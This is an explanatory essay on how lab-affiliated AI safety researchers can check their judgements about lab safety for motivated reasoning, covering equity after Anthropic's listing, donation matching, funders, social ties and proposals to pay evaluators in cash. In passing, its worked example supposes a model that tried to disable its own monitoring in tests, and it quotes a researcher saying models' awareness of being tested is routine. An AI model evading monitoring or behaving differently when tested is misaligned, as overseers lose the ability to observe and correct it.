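# How AI safety researchers with ties to AI labs can check their own beliefs about lab safety for bias

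## What motivated reasoning is and where safety researchers' interests lie

The companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (here called labs), employ researchers to find out whether those models are dangerous. Suppose one such researcher at Anthropic must advise on whether the next model is safe to release. Part of her pay has been equity (shares or options that become hers after a set time), and she holds about $10 million of it. If she advises a delay and the share price drops 5%, she loses $500,000. If she advises release and is wrong, other people bear most of the harm. She intends to judge honestly, but she still needs a way to check whether she has. Many outside experts on lab safety have the same problem, because they depend on the labs for grants, data or friends.

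A safety researcher with ties to an AI lab has a conflict of interest because her duty to judge the lab fairly competes with something she stands to gain or lose. She would have this conflict even if her judgement were flawless. It may cause motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true, usually without noticing.

Motivated reasoning differs from lying because people don't notice they are doing it. A researcher who approves a model's release despite thinking it dangerous knows what she is doing, and an audit or the threat of punishment might stop her. Those measures do little about a colleague who sincerely believes the model is safe to release.

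Confirmation bias is harder to tell apart from motivated reasoning. It means favouring evidence for what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. A pessimist who expects AI to end in disaster, but would be delighted to be wrong, can still read every ambiguous test result as bad news. The psychologist Ziva Kunda published an experiment in 1987 that separates the two. People read an article linking caffeine to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Coffee drinking made no such difference among men, who had nothing to fear from the disease. If the women had doubted the article only because they already believed coffee was harmless, men who drank a lot of coffee should have doubted it too.

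Most studies do not separate wishes from beliefs this clearly. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Herd treats confirmation bias as the overall effect and motivated reasoning as one of several causes. Herd, who studied cognitive bias for a US intelligence research programme before moving to AI alignment, lists other causes that are partly rational, such as starting from different prior beliefs or distrusting a source from the opposing side.

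Selection also affects what a lab's staff believe, because people who already trust a lab are more likely to join it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leadership did not take safety seriously enough, and that most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. Many of those people presumably believed in the project before it paid them anything. Selection also affects who stays. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns, and each such departure leaves the remaining staff a little more trusting on average, even if nobody who stayed has changed their mind.

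A poll showing that Anthropic's staff trust Anthropic would be weak evidence about whether equity distorts their thinking. One would also need to know what they believed before they joined. Whether they trusted the company already or came to trust it after joining, an outsider should hesitate to count their agreement as independent judgments. The difference matters more to the researcher herself, since she can at least ask whether her views changed after she was hired, and in which direction.

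### How it works, step by step

Kunda gave the standard account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). When people reason, they may want an accurate answer, a particular answer, or both. Those who want a particular answer can believe it only if they can make a case for it that looks reasonable to them. Within that limit, their wish influences which memories they recall and which rules of inference they apply. Since no single step looks dishonest, they feel that they have been objective.

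Suppose the researcher's team has tested a model, and in a few runs it tried to disable its own monitoring. Her wish for a clean result can bias her assessment at five points.

**Choosing the question.** She can ask whether the model is worse than the one already on sale, or whether the company could justify the risk to a stranger who gets none of the profit. Both questions are sensible, but they may lead to opposite decisions about release from the same data. Experiments reveal the least about this step. Herd notes that typical studies give participants the question and too little time for framing to matter much.

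**Searching for evidence.** She decides which logs to read and which colleagues to consult. There is fairly strong evidence that bias affects this kind of choice. A 2009 meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues, summarised by Herd, found that when people picked articles or arguments from a list, the odds of choosing one that agreed with them were 1.92 times the odds of choosing one that did not.

People examine evidence more closely when they dislike what it suggests. Taber and Lodge (2006) asked students to rate political arguments, told them to set their feelings aside, and timed them. The students with the strongest views and the most knowledge spent 25–50% longer on arguments against their side. According to Herd, they used the extra time mostly to find fault, with six or more disparaging thoughts per opposing argument and about half a thought in its favour.

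Months after reading evidence about a lab's safety, a researcher may recall the reassuring results more easily than the troubling ones. The evidence for this effect is weaker than for the other parts of motivated reasoning. In the memory studies that Herd looked at, the results range from about 10% better recall of agreeable evidence to no difference, and a few show the reverse.

**Deciding when to stop.** A researcher may write up her results if the tests come out clean, but look for a bug in the test if they come out badly. Tests do have bugs, so she may have a good technical reason for every rerun, but rerunning only the failures makes her more likely to clear a dangerous model. Suppose such a model passes a noisy test by luck 20% of the time. If she repeats the test after each failure, up to three runs in all, and stops at the first pass, the chance of wrongly clearing the model rises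 from 20% to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

None of these experiments used AI safety researchers. The participants were mostly students or paid online volunteers, often judging political questions in short sessions. Some of the extra scrutiny is also defensible, because a result that contradicts a well-supported expectation is more likely to be a mistake. But this justifies extra scrutiny only when a researcher had good grounds to expect a different result, not when she just hoped for one. Herd thinks the effects compound from one step to the next, and that expertise does not usually reduce them because skilled reasoners are better at justifying errors as well as correcting them.

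### The beliefs at stake

Of the beliefs she has a stake in, the easiest to check is whether a particular model is safe to release. Other people can rerun the tests, and a bad call may come to light within months. It is much harder to check whether the lab's overall safety plan will work, because the plan is meant for systems that do not exist yet. Judging whether the lab does more good than harm means comparing the world with one nobody can observe, in which the lab never existed and its staff, money and customers went elsewhere. To judge whether her own job helps, she has to answer all of these questions and also guess who would do the work if she left.

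Herd argues that bias has more influence where there is less direct evidence. If so, a researcher should worry most about the broad beliefs that led her to join the lab, and least about her reading of a test log. Those broad beliefs are also harder to give up than a view about one model, because changing her mind about the lab may mean resigning rather than just having an awkward meeting.

Anthropic's own share prospectus, as Nolan reports, warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An employee can hold that view and keep her job, her shares and her friends, so her interests do not push her towards thinking AI harmless. They push her away from thinking that this company, in particular, should slow down or stop, because holding that view could put all three at risk.

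### Salary and equity

Cash pay at the labs is high. An informal estimate from late 2025 put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year, though that figure may include some equity. Many staff now hold shares worth far more than that.

Anthropic became the first major AI lab to go public when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), it offered 980 million shares at $83 each, the largest offering on record. Its shares closed the first day at $97.17, which made the company worth roughly $1.75 trillion. After its banks took up an option to buy more, the final number of shares sold was 1.127 billion (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion at $83 a share.

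Cameron (2026), in the widely read *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, puts the company's market value at the first close at $1.27 trillion, which looks like an error. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, reports a value of $1.5 trillion at the $83 offer price. Scaling that to the closing price of $97.17 gives about $1.76 trillion.

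Employees hold a very large share of this. From the company's filings, Cameron counts about 1.8 billion employee stock options, at an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion shares' worth of other equity awards. Fore values employees' holdings at $232 billion at the offer price, or about $44 million for each of some 5,300 employees. That average is misleading because early hires hold so much. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 hold more than $100 million. If that estimate is right, the median employee holds around $10 million, which is why the researcher in the example holds that amount.

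Her wealth also changes quickly. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), an automated news summary drawing partly on CNBC, records a low of $73.85 in the week after the listing and a close of $106.45 on 30 November. A holding worth $10 million at the offer price would have risen from $8.9 million to $12.8 million within days, a gain of about seven years' pay at $550,000.

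She could not have sold most of her stock. Fore reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day, and another 35% becomes eligible for sale after the company reports its 2026 earnings. The other 55% stays restricted for longer, so most of her wealth will still depend on the company when she judges at least the next model or two.

Anthropic recognises the problem of financial interests at the top of its structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which generally has the power to elect a majority of the board, are meant to be "financially disinterested". Researchers who test the models, however, commonly hold equity. Some have thought hard about this, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who accepted his equity for the time being while acknowledging the conflict of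 interest.

### Donation matching

Many lab employees plan to give away much of the money, but donation matching may still give them an interest in the company's success. Employees have said publicly that early Anthropic staff could pledge up to half their equity to charity and have the company add three times as much, while later joiners get a one-for-one match on up to a quarter. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reports that the company records the cost as a non-cash expense, which is consistent with a match paid in shares.

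Suppose the researcher joined early and pledged half of her $10 million. Her charities stand to receive $5 million from her and $15 million from the company, and she keeps $5 million. The pledge halves her personal stake in the share price, but the total stake, counting causes she cares about, grows from $10 million to $25 million. If the share price falls 10% before anyone sells, she loses $500,000 and her charities lose $2 million. A generous person may find the charities' loss harder to accept than her own.

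Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that the company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. A founder could give away 98% of the shares held at the listing and still have a say in the founders' controlling vote, so the founders could fulfill the pledge without losing control of the company.

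People who have never worked at a lab may also benefit from this money. Woo, in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, describes philanthropies talking to AI employees as potential donors, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that nonprofits are preparing to use the proceeds to grow. A nonprofit that expects donations from Anthropic staff has some reason to hope the share price doesn't fall and to speak politely about the company.

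### Careers, access and friends

Other ties are harder to value in money. A lab researcher who decides that frontier AI development should stop would need to find different work, and so would an independent researcher who is good at running experiments on large models and enjoys it. Someone outside the labs who hopes to join one next year has a reason to be tactful about them now.

Outside evaluators depend on AI developers for access to unreleased models. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, can test such a model only if the developer agrees, and a developer that disliked METR's last report can take longer to grant access for the next one. Developers sometimes fund evaluators' work too. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems that the research group Epoch AI built for testing models.

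Friends and spouses also tie researchers to labs. AI safety is a small field whose members share houses, marry each other and move between the same few organisations. A spouse's shares are household money, so US federal ethics law treats a spouse's financial interest like the official's own. Friendship creates social rather than financial pressure, since a researcher who publicly calls a lab reckless may be criticising her friends. Some Anthropic employees who hold equity think this social pressure affects them more than their shares do.

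### Funders who hold lab shares

A researcher with none of these ties can still be paid by someone who has them. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz is the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits and was one of Anthropic's earliest investors, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). In early 2025 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake, which would now be worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

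In a September 2026 social media post, the account kevinnbass (2026) claimed that Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, holds the stake, and that it is worth more than $7 billion and makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. The account concluded that METR and other groups funded from the same source cannot assess Anthropic independently. The dollar figure remains unconfirmed. Readers can check the claims about the stake against the foundation's annual tax return, Form 990-PF, which US private foundations must make public and which lists their investments.

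The figure would not support the conclusion anyway. If the nonprofit holding the shares also makes AI safety grants, then a higher Anthropic share price means more money for grantees. That gives them a financial interest in the company's success, but it doesn't show how much the interest biases their findings. Moskovitz himself told the Times that Anthropic and the other leading labs should slow down and stop racing, even though that could reduce the value of the shares.

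## The case for removing the financial interest

When Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, they gave up any personal profit from it. Some people in AI safety think that anyone who judges a lab's models should likewise have nothing to gain from its share price. They argue that even an honest researcher cannot tell from the inside which of her conclusions her interests have influenced, so she cannot correct the bias herself, but removing the interest works without her having to detect it.

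In an online discussion in late 2025, an Anthropic employee wrote that their equity didn't seem to affect them when they argued inside the company for things that would cost it money. They said they could hardly remember thinking about the equity. Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is poor evidence that it has no effect. The employee stood by their view but accepted that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it.

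Some potential investors reason the same way. One commenter in a discussion titled *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried* said they avoided investing in Anthropic mainly because they didn't want to signal approval of its plans, but also because they feared becoming biased towards it "in my thoughts and speech".

### Scholl's proposal

Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, pointed out in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024) that nearly all lab staff receive much of their pay in equity, including those who decide whether a model is safe to build and release. That equity would probably lose value if the lab stopped releasing models, so almost everyone responsible for raising the alarm would lose money by doing so. Scholl proposed that labs pay these people in cash instead.

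If Anthropic had paid the researcher in cash instead of giving her $10 million of stock, and she had put the money in a fund with no AI shares, advice that lowered Anthropic's share price would cost her nothing directly.

In November 2025 Carlsmith was leaving the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, to help write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. Scholl asked him why he felt comfortable taking equity. Scholl thought people in such a job should take the basic precaution of making sure they won't lose huge sums if they conclude that further training is unsafe. Carlsmith took the equity for the time being. Scholl thought such people should ideally sell their shares in other AI companies too, but that their own employer's shares mattered much more because their decisions affect that price most.

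Scholl also questioned Holden Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, in an exchange in *All of Adam_Scholl's Comments + Replies*. Karnofsky was working on AI policy, and Scholl guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money from a pause in AI development. Scholl asked whether he had considered selling equity. Karnofsky answered that his wife did not plan to sell all of it, partly because the shares carried important voting rights. A founder who sells may hand control to investors who care less about safety, but most evaluators hold too few shares for a sale to affect who controls the company.

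### Whether equity makes an alarm more credible

One commenter, who had already suggested a similar scheme to other people, objected that evaluators who hold equity lose money by raising an alarm, which gives colleagues more reason to believe they are sincere. The commenter added that evaluators on special terms, unlike those on normal pay, may look like members of a rival "AI safety" tribe instead of ordinary colleagues. A company may accept a costly decision more readily from people it sees as its own.

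The first part of this objection is right about alarms but leaves out what happens when nobody raises one. Suppose a lab tests 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. With invented numbers, the two pay schemes might compare like this:

| | Evaluators with cash pay | Evaluators with equity |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Safe models flagged by mistake | 9 of 90 | 1 of 90 |
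| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 47% | 80% |
| Chance that an unflagged model is dangerous | 2.4% | 6.3% |

In this case, equity leads evaluators to raise fewer doubtful alarms, so each alarm is more believable. But it also leads them to miss six dangerous models instead of two, which makes an all-clear less trustworthy. Labs release most of the models they finish, so they rely on all-clears far more often than on alarms.

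The commenter thought labs should pay evaluators in cash, not equity. They granted that the case for equity would be fairly good if all evaluators were complete altruists, but noted that a sacrifice is a weaker signal when it comes from someone who doesn't care about money.

A second commenter replied that the objection was backwards, because an evaluator should estimate the risk and the company should then act on the estimate by rules it set in advance. If the evaluator's loyalty or personal sacrifice changes the outcome, the company's risk management is already broken. The first commenter agreed but did not expect real labs to work that well, so the two disagreed more about managers than about evaluators. Paying evaluators in cash helps if the main problem is that they stay silent, but it does little good and might even make things worse if managers ignore their warnings.

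The signal is weaker still outside the company. A participant in the Carlsmith discussion said that the public struggles to tell what is in a lab's interest, and that many people think companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. Those people may take a warning of disaster from an employee with shares as advertising. Colleagues are more likely to understand that the employee stands to lose money along with them.

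### What cash would cost

Another commenter estimated that mid-level lab engineers and researchers earn $800,000–900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash for a thousand of them would cost roughly $600 million a year. Others replied that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks. At the same pay, replacing the equity of fifty evaluators would cost about $28 million a year, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic raised in its listing.

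Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. Executives make the final decision on a release, and engineers who build a model may see a problem before any evaluator does. One commenter would have preferred that no technical or policy staff hold equity, so that many more people could assess the evidence without this distortion. Restricting equity for only a few jobs would also make it awkward for staff to move into or out of them.

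Commenters also proposed more unusual kinds of pay. "Windfall equity" would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. Under another proposal, evaluators would earn nothing until events proved them right, and then collect a large prize. A critic of the prize pointed out that it would exclude people without other income, and that evaluators who were short of money would be easier to influence.

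Removing the financial interest would also cost evaluators money. Someone who took cash instead of shares in Anthropic's early years would have missed almost all of the rise in the share price, even if the cash had matched the shares' value at the time. A researcher who refuses equity and gets no cash in return gives up even more. If people expected only safety staff to give up equity, some good researchers would probably choose to build models instead.

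Now that Anthropic is a public company, its employees could get most of the benefit of cash pay by selling shares as soon as they vest, but sale restrictions currently rule this out for most of their stock. An evaluator who has seen the test results of an unreleased model may also have inside information, so she would need to schedule her sales well in advance. Staff at private companies have fewer options. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) profiles Andrew Ho, a former OpenAI researcher with $700,000 of equity that he considers overvalued. His case also shows that people who hold shares can still reach conclusions that are bad for the price.

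### Kokotajlo and Coxon

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, putting about $1.7 million at risk, which he said was around 85% of his family's net worth.

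Vox published the terms in May 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Within days, OpenAI released former employees from the promise unless it had made the same promise to them, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

Such terms can mislead even an unbiased researcher. If she had asked around about OpenAI in 2023, she would have heard from satisfied employees but much less from disillusioned former ones, many of whom could not speak freely. Cash pay would also reduce this problem, since a company can't easily threaten to take back salary that someone has already spent.

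Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 cost him less than Kokotajlo had risked. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon had been there for four months, and employees' shares begin to vest after six. He could have collected his first shares two months later, at around the time of the stock market listing. Unlike Kokotajlo, he gave up pay he had not yet earned, as most people do when they leave a job. But few people would have left with only two months to wait unless they felt strongly or cared little about the money.

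Coxon told Mills that he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's main rival. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", so part of his criticism went against his remaining interest. His OpenAI equity would be a reason for suspicion if he had criticised only Anthropic.

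A person who makes a sacrifice for a belief very probably holds it sincerely. The sacrifice is much weaker evidence that the belief is true, because people have made greater sacrifices for false ones. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would make it do so. Outsiders can therefore learn from his resignation what a well-placed person predicts, but his equity has no bearing on whether the prediction is right.

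The day after Coxon's announcement, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly that AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance at over 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. As The Next Web notes, such probabilities are not measurements. Hubinger presumably held equity in the company at the time.

Coxon and Hubinger disagreed about Anthropic itself. Coxon said it was not acting responsibly, while Hubinger believed it was trying its best. An employee's interests are most likely to bias their view of their own company, so equity's effect on judgement could explain the disagreement. But the disagreement could also arise without any such effect, because people who lose faith in a company tend to leave.

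### What remains after the shares are gone

Suppose the researcher sells all her shares and then advises a delay. She still has a job that pays $550,000 a year. If her advice adds 5 percentage points to the chance that she loses it, and her next job would pay $350,000 a year less for five years, her expected loss is 5% of $1.75 million, or $87,500. If she had kept the shares, she would also have lost $500,000 when their price fell. On these assumptions, selling removes about 85% of her financial stake in the decision.

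Selling shares removes less of the financial interest of a recent hire who holds $500,000 in equity. A 5% fall would cost her only $25,000, so most of her financial stake is her salary. Scholl's proposal would make the biggest difference for long-serving staff, who probably also have the most say over releases. Replacing equity with cash also makes losing the job more painful. A lab that wanted independent evaluators would have to protect them from being fired for an unwelcome verdict, perhaps by guaranteeing a year or two of severance pay.

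Researchers can't divest from their friendships or reputation the way they can from equity. Some employees treat the strength of these social ties as a reason not to worry about their equity. One commenter concluded instead that researchers should refuse equity and also plan explicitly how to resist the views of the people around them. This seems right when refusing equity means giving up little money, since removing a small bias is still worthwhile when a larger one is hard to remove. It is less convincing for someone who would have to give up millions of dollars.

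Some people conclude that safety researchers should not work at labs at all. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) argues that working long hours among people who are "paid like you are" damages a person's judgement about safety. Ellen gives the example of a lab researcher who offered to read an outline of the problem of controlling advanced AI but never did, apparently because they were too busy. This is weak evidence, since busy people in any job leave long documents unread.

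Some critics make the stronger argument that a lab adjusts its picture of itself as responsible to justify whatever it does, and that staff who can't go along with this leave or lose their jobs. Someone who does alignment work at a lab replied that employees can disagree with their employer without inventing excuses for it, though people who find this difficult should work elsewhere. That is sensible advice, but following it requires researchers to judge how well they resist social pressure, and supporters of Scholl's proposal distrust that kind of self-assessment.

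Carlsmith took these worries seriously even though he chose to join a lab. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he acknowledged that the company might be an echo chamber and that people absorb the views around them. He also worried that having so many safety researchers at one company could encourage groupthink and make people less willing to criticise it.

Benjamin, a staff member at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, disagreed with Ellen, arguing that a lab job, even one outside safety, can be the best step for some people. Another commenter argued that beliefs within an organisation converge over time, so a lab that employs persuasive people who worry about safety will become more worried itself. But those employees' views will change too, and one new employee among thousands will probably move further towards the company's views than the company moves towards hers.

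Leaving a lab doesn't end the financial interest either. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The next wave of such money depends on AI companies' stock market listings. A researcher who moved from Anthropic to Redwood would therefore still have an interest in the share price, though a much weaker one than before.

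A researcher who leaves the lab would also see less of the evidence. Coxon could tell Mills that models' awareness of being tested was "just a daily fact" of working with them because he had worked with them himself. She would keep what she learned at the lab, but it would go out of date as the lab trained new models.

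## The case for keeping the job and the equity and managing the bias

A researcher who turns down the job or the shares also gives up whatever good she could have done with them. In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith made the fullest public case for accepting both, in the post announcing his move to Anthropic. He agrees with Scholl that the conflict of interest is real, but thinks the job may be worth it if he takes precautions.

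Although the post makes a case for working at a lab, it is also critical of labs. Carlsmith wrote that the technology Anthropic is building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself might play an important part in this. He thought a wiser world would not let any company try to build superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human) with today's knowledge.

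### Why he took the job

Carlsmith wanted to influence Claude's character and thought his background in philosophy suited the work. He joined Anthropic to help write a document that, according to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes the model's behaviour. He also raised the objection that an AI that causes a catastrophe will probably be one that disobeys its instructions, so better instructions might not help much. He gave this some weight but decided the work was still worth trying.

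He also wanted to see how a lab works. He had written about advanced AI from a distance for years and hoped to find out what his plan for making it safe had missed. This reason holds even if Anthropic does more harm than good, since he could learn a lot there and then leave.

His best guess was that Anthropic does more good than harm, because a leading lab can study the newest models, publish evidence of danger and support regulation with more authority than an outsider. He was less sure of this than he would like, and he distrusted any argument that relied on the company making crippling commercial sacrifices. But he didn't think the decision depended on this guess, because he knew people doing good work at institutions he considered worse.

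An employee has a strong interest in believing that her lab is better than whoever would replace it. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for building superintelligence is that someone else would otherwise do it, and he warns that people can easily misuse this argument. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that many safety researchers at AI companies feel trapped by it, because they think less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped. Benton is about as worried as Carlsmith, but left Anthropic to join METR. So a lab employee's worry about AI doesn't show that her choice of job is unbiased.

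### Why he accepted the equity

When Scholl challenged him about the equity, Carlsmith replied that it creates two problems. It can bias his judgment, and even if he saw everything clearly, the best decision for a shareholder may not be the best one for the world. A researcher might judge correctly that a model is dangerous and still not want to lose money by saying so. Carlsmith accepted that refusing equity would go a long way towards solving both problems.

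He kept the equity because it could be worth a lot. He could donate some of it, and he thought many people who share his values should be glad that various Anthropic employees had not refused theirs, depending on how much they give and to whom. He was also open about wanting some of it for himself, to help his family, pay for his own projects and make it easier to change careers.

Equity helps a researcher become independent only after she sells it. Until then, it gives her a reason to want the company to do well, and unvested shares give her a reason to stay. On the day Anthropic listed, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether its newly rich staff would leave. If many do, that would support Carlsmith's point about freedom.

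Carlsmith was also unsure what rule to recommend to others, partly because safety jobs would attract fewer good researchers if people expected safety staff to give up their equity for nothing.

### The employee who notices no effect

The Anthropic employee who could hardly remember thinking about their equity went further than Carlsmith. They thought the equity barely affected their decisions, and gave several reasons besides their own memory.

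One was that they put little effort into reducing their taxes, when they would expect to try harder if the value of their equity were steering them. Behaviour is better evidence than introspection, but this is the wrong behaviour to look at, since plenty of people put off tax planning because it is tedious and would still hate to lose half a million dollars.

The employee had pledged half their equity to charity, and admitted that this gave them another reason to want Anthropic to succeed. But their colleagues hold far more equity and will give to similar causes, so the employee estimated that even without any shares, they would have 99% as much altruistic reason to want the company to do well.

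This is a good argument that giving up their own shares would change little about that altruistic interest, but it doesn't show that the interest is small. Suppose colleagues plan to give $10 billion of stock to causes the researcher cares about. A 5% fall in the share price would cost those causes $500 million, a thousand times what she would lose on her own shares.

The employee thought their social and professional surroundings biased them far more than money did. The influences they listed were a stable, high-status job, a fear of hurting people's feelings and the appeal of having inside knowledge. They guessed that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco has at least ten times as much effect on a person's views as equity does.

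Nobody seems to have measured this, and personal accounts differ. *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026) recalls a mixture of fear and greed that "paralyzed me at Anthropic" three years earlier. Vendrov returned to the Bay Area in 2026, found the same mood everywhere and left after two weeks. That fits the employee's view that location matters. But Vendrov also describes constant rumours about funding rounds and financial arrangements, so it may be hard to separate the effect of money from that of friends who talk about it.

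Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. If so, the employee's report of noticing no influence is weak evidence that there is none. Suppose that 95% of employees whose equity has no effect on them would report noticing none, and that 80% of those whose equity does affect them would report the same. Someone who starts out thinking the two cases equally likely should then raise the chance that an employee is unaffected from 50% to only 54% after hearing such a report. The 95% and 80% are invented, but the second figure should be high because motivated reasoning usually goes unnoticed.

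The employee accepted that this was a real risk but felt quite sure that equity accounted for only a tiny part of their biases. They thought they had good grounds for this belief, though they couldn't convey them in writing. They may be right, since people know things about themselves that others don't. But people also tend to see bias more readily in others than in themselves, which is a reason to distrust this kind of confidence.

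Someone else in the discussion doubted that a person whose judgement could be swayed by money was right for the job. The reply was that the decision will rarely look like a choice between money and human survival, because the evidence about a model will be ambiguous, and even honourable people tend to rationalise when it is.

The employee had considered giving up all their equity, mainly to show the public that at least one insider had no financial stake. They accepted that the case for doing so was stronger for Carlsmith, who may one day need strangers to trust his judgement about whether Anthropic should stop.

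### Carlsmith's safeguards

Carlsmith described five precautions, four in the post and the last in his reply to Scholl:

- **Published views.** He had made many of his core views about AI public before joining.
- **Freedom to write.** He needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he keeps the communications team informally updated on what he plans to write about AI. If he ends up unable to do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wants, he will see that as a strong reason to leave.
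- **Contact with other views.** He plans a conscious effort to stay in touch with people who have a variety of perspectives on AI.
- **Secure finances.** He will try to keep his lifestyle and commitments such that he would be very comfortable financially if he left, or if Anthropic's equity and the wider AI industry lost value.
- **Willingness to divest.** He accepts the equity for now, but will keep thinking and talking to colleagues, friends and advisers about it. If he decides that he should sell it or give it up, he will.

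He declined to promise that his views would never move towards those of his colleagues, because he didn't think he had strong enough reason to mistrust his future conclusions in advance. This is sensible, since he joined partly to learn, and someone who rules out learning anything favourable to Anthropic is biased too. But if he trusts the company more in two years, he will need some way to tell whether the evidence or socialising with his colleagues persuaded him.

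### What each safeguard would catch

Carlsmith's published views would help to catch a gradual drift towards the company's position. Anyone can compare them with what he writes later, so this is the easiest safeguard for an outsider to check. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which he published after he joined, still supports slowing AI development when safety requires it. He would make it illegal for a company to proceed with AI that might kill everyone unless a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. He points out that this is "vastly more" than the law now requires of AI companies.

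So his views on regulation don't seem to have softened, although he had planned the series of essays before he joined and may have worked out some of the argument by then. A better test would be his view on whether Anthropic should stop even if its rivals don't. A law that binds every company would hurt Anthropic much less than a pause that lets its rivals overtake it. In November 2025 he thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone. If he came to think this was never a good idea, readers would have reason to ask why. But they would learn of the change only when he next wrote about it, and they still couldn't be sure whether he had learned something or his views had drifted.

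If Anthropic refused to let him publish something, Carlsmith would know at once, but outsiders would notice only if he went quiet, perhaps after several months. He hasn't gone quiet so far. His public list of posts includes one in December 2025 and another in January 2026, about the same pace as in the autumn before he joined, but the list doesn't show what he left out. The approval rule also covers the subject he has the most inside knowledge of. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) says he is speaking only for himself, but the talk was about the kind of document he helped write at Anthropic, so he presumably needed the company's approval to publish it. He could make this safeguard easier to check by reporting once a year how often Anthropic had asked him to change or drop something.

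Staying in touch with people who disagree could expose him to arguments that nobody at Anthropic makes. His friends outside the company might notice if he stopped calling or began to sound like a press release, but they have no obligation to tell him by any particular date. Outsiders can see a little of this contact in his essay on restraint, where he thanks Katja Grace, David Krueger, Thomas Larsen and Toby Ord, all known mainly for work outside the labs. But he could meet critics and still not weigh their arguments fairly. The students in Taber and Lodge's study read opposing arguments mostly to find fault with them. He would give outsiders better evidence of fairness if he occasionally named a critic's argument that had changed his mind.

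Researchers with secure finances would not have to stay in a job for the money after coming to think the job was wrong. They can check whether their finances are secure at any time by working out a budget without the salary or the shares. Outsiders can't check this unless the researchers publish their accounts.

But a researcher who can afford a loss may still mind it. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and had fallen to $88.30 by the close on 20 November. The researcher in the example could still pay her bills after losing about $2.8 million on paper, but she would probably care about the loss when advising on the next release.

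Carlsmith's willingness to divest would help if his role or his understanding of the conflict changed. This safeguard is harder to check than his others, and probably easier to put off. The shares of someone who joined in mid-November 2025 would begin to vest around mid-May 2026 under the six-month rule that Coxon described to Mills. On the day Anthropic listed, current and former staff and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares, but MarketWatch notes that there was no immediate way to know how many they sold. Carlsmith does not appear to have said publicly what he has done with his equity, or how well his precautions have worked.

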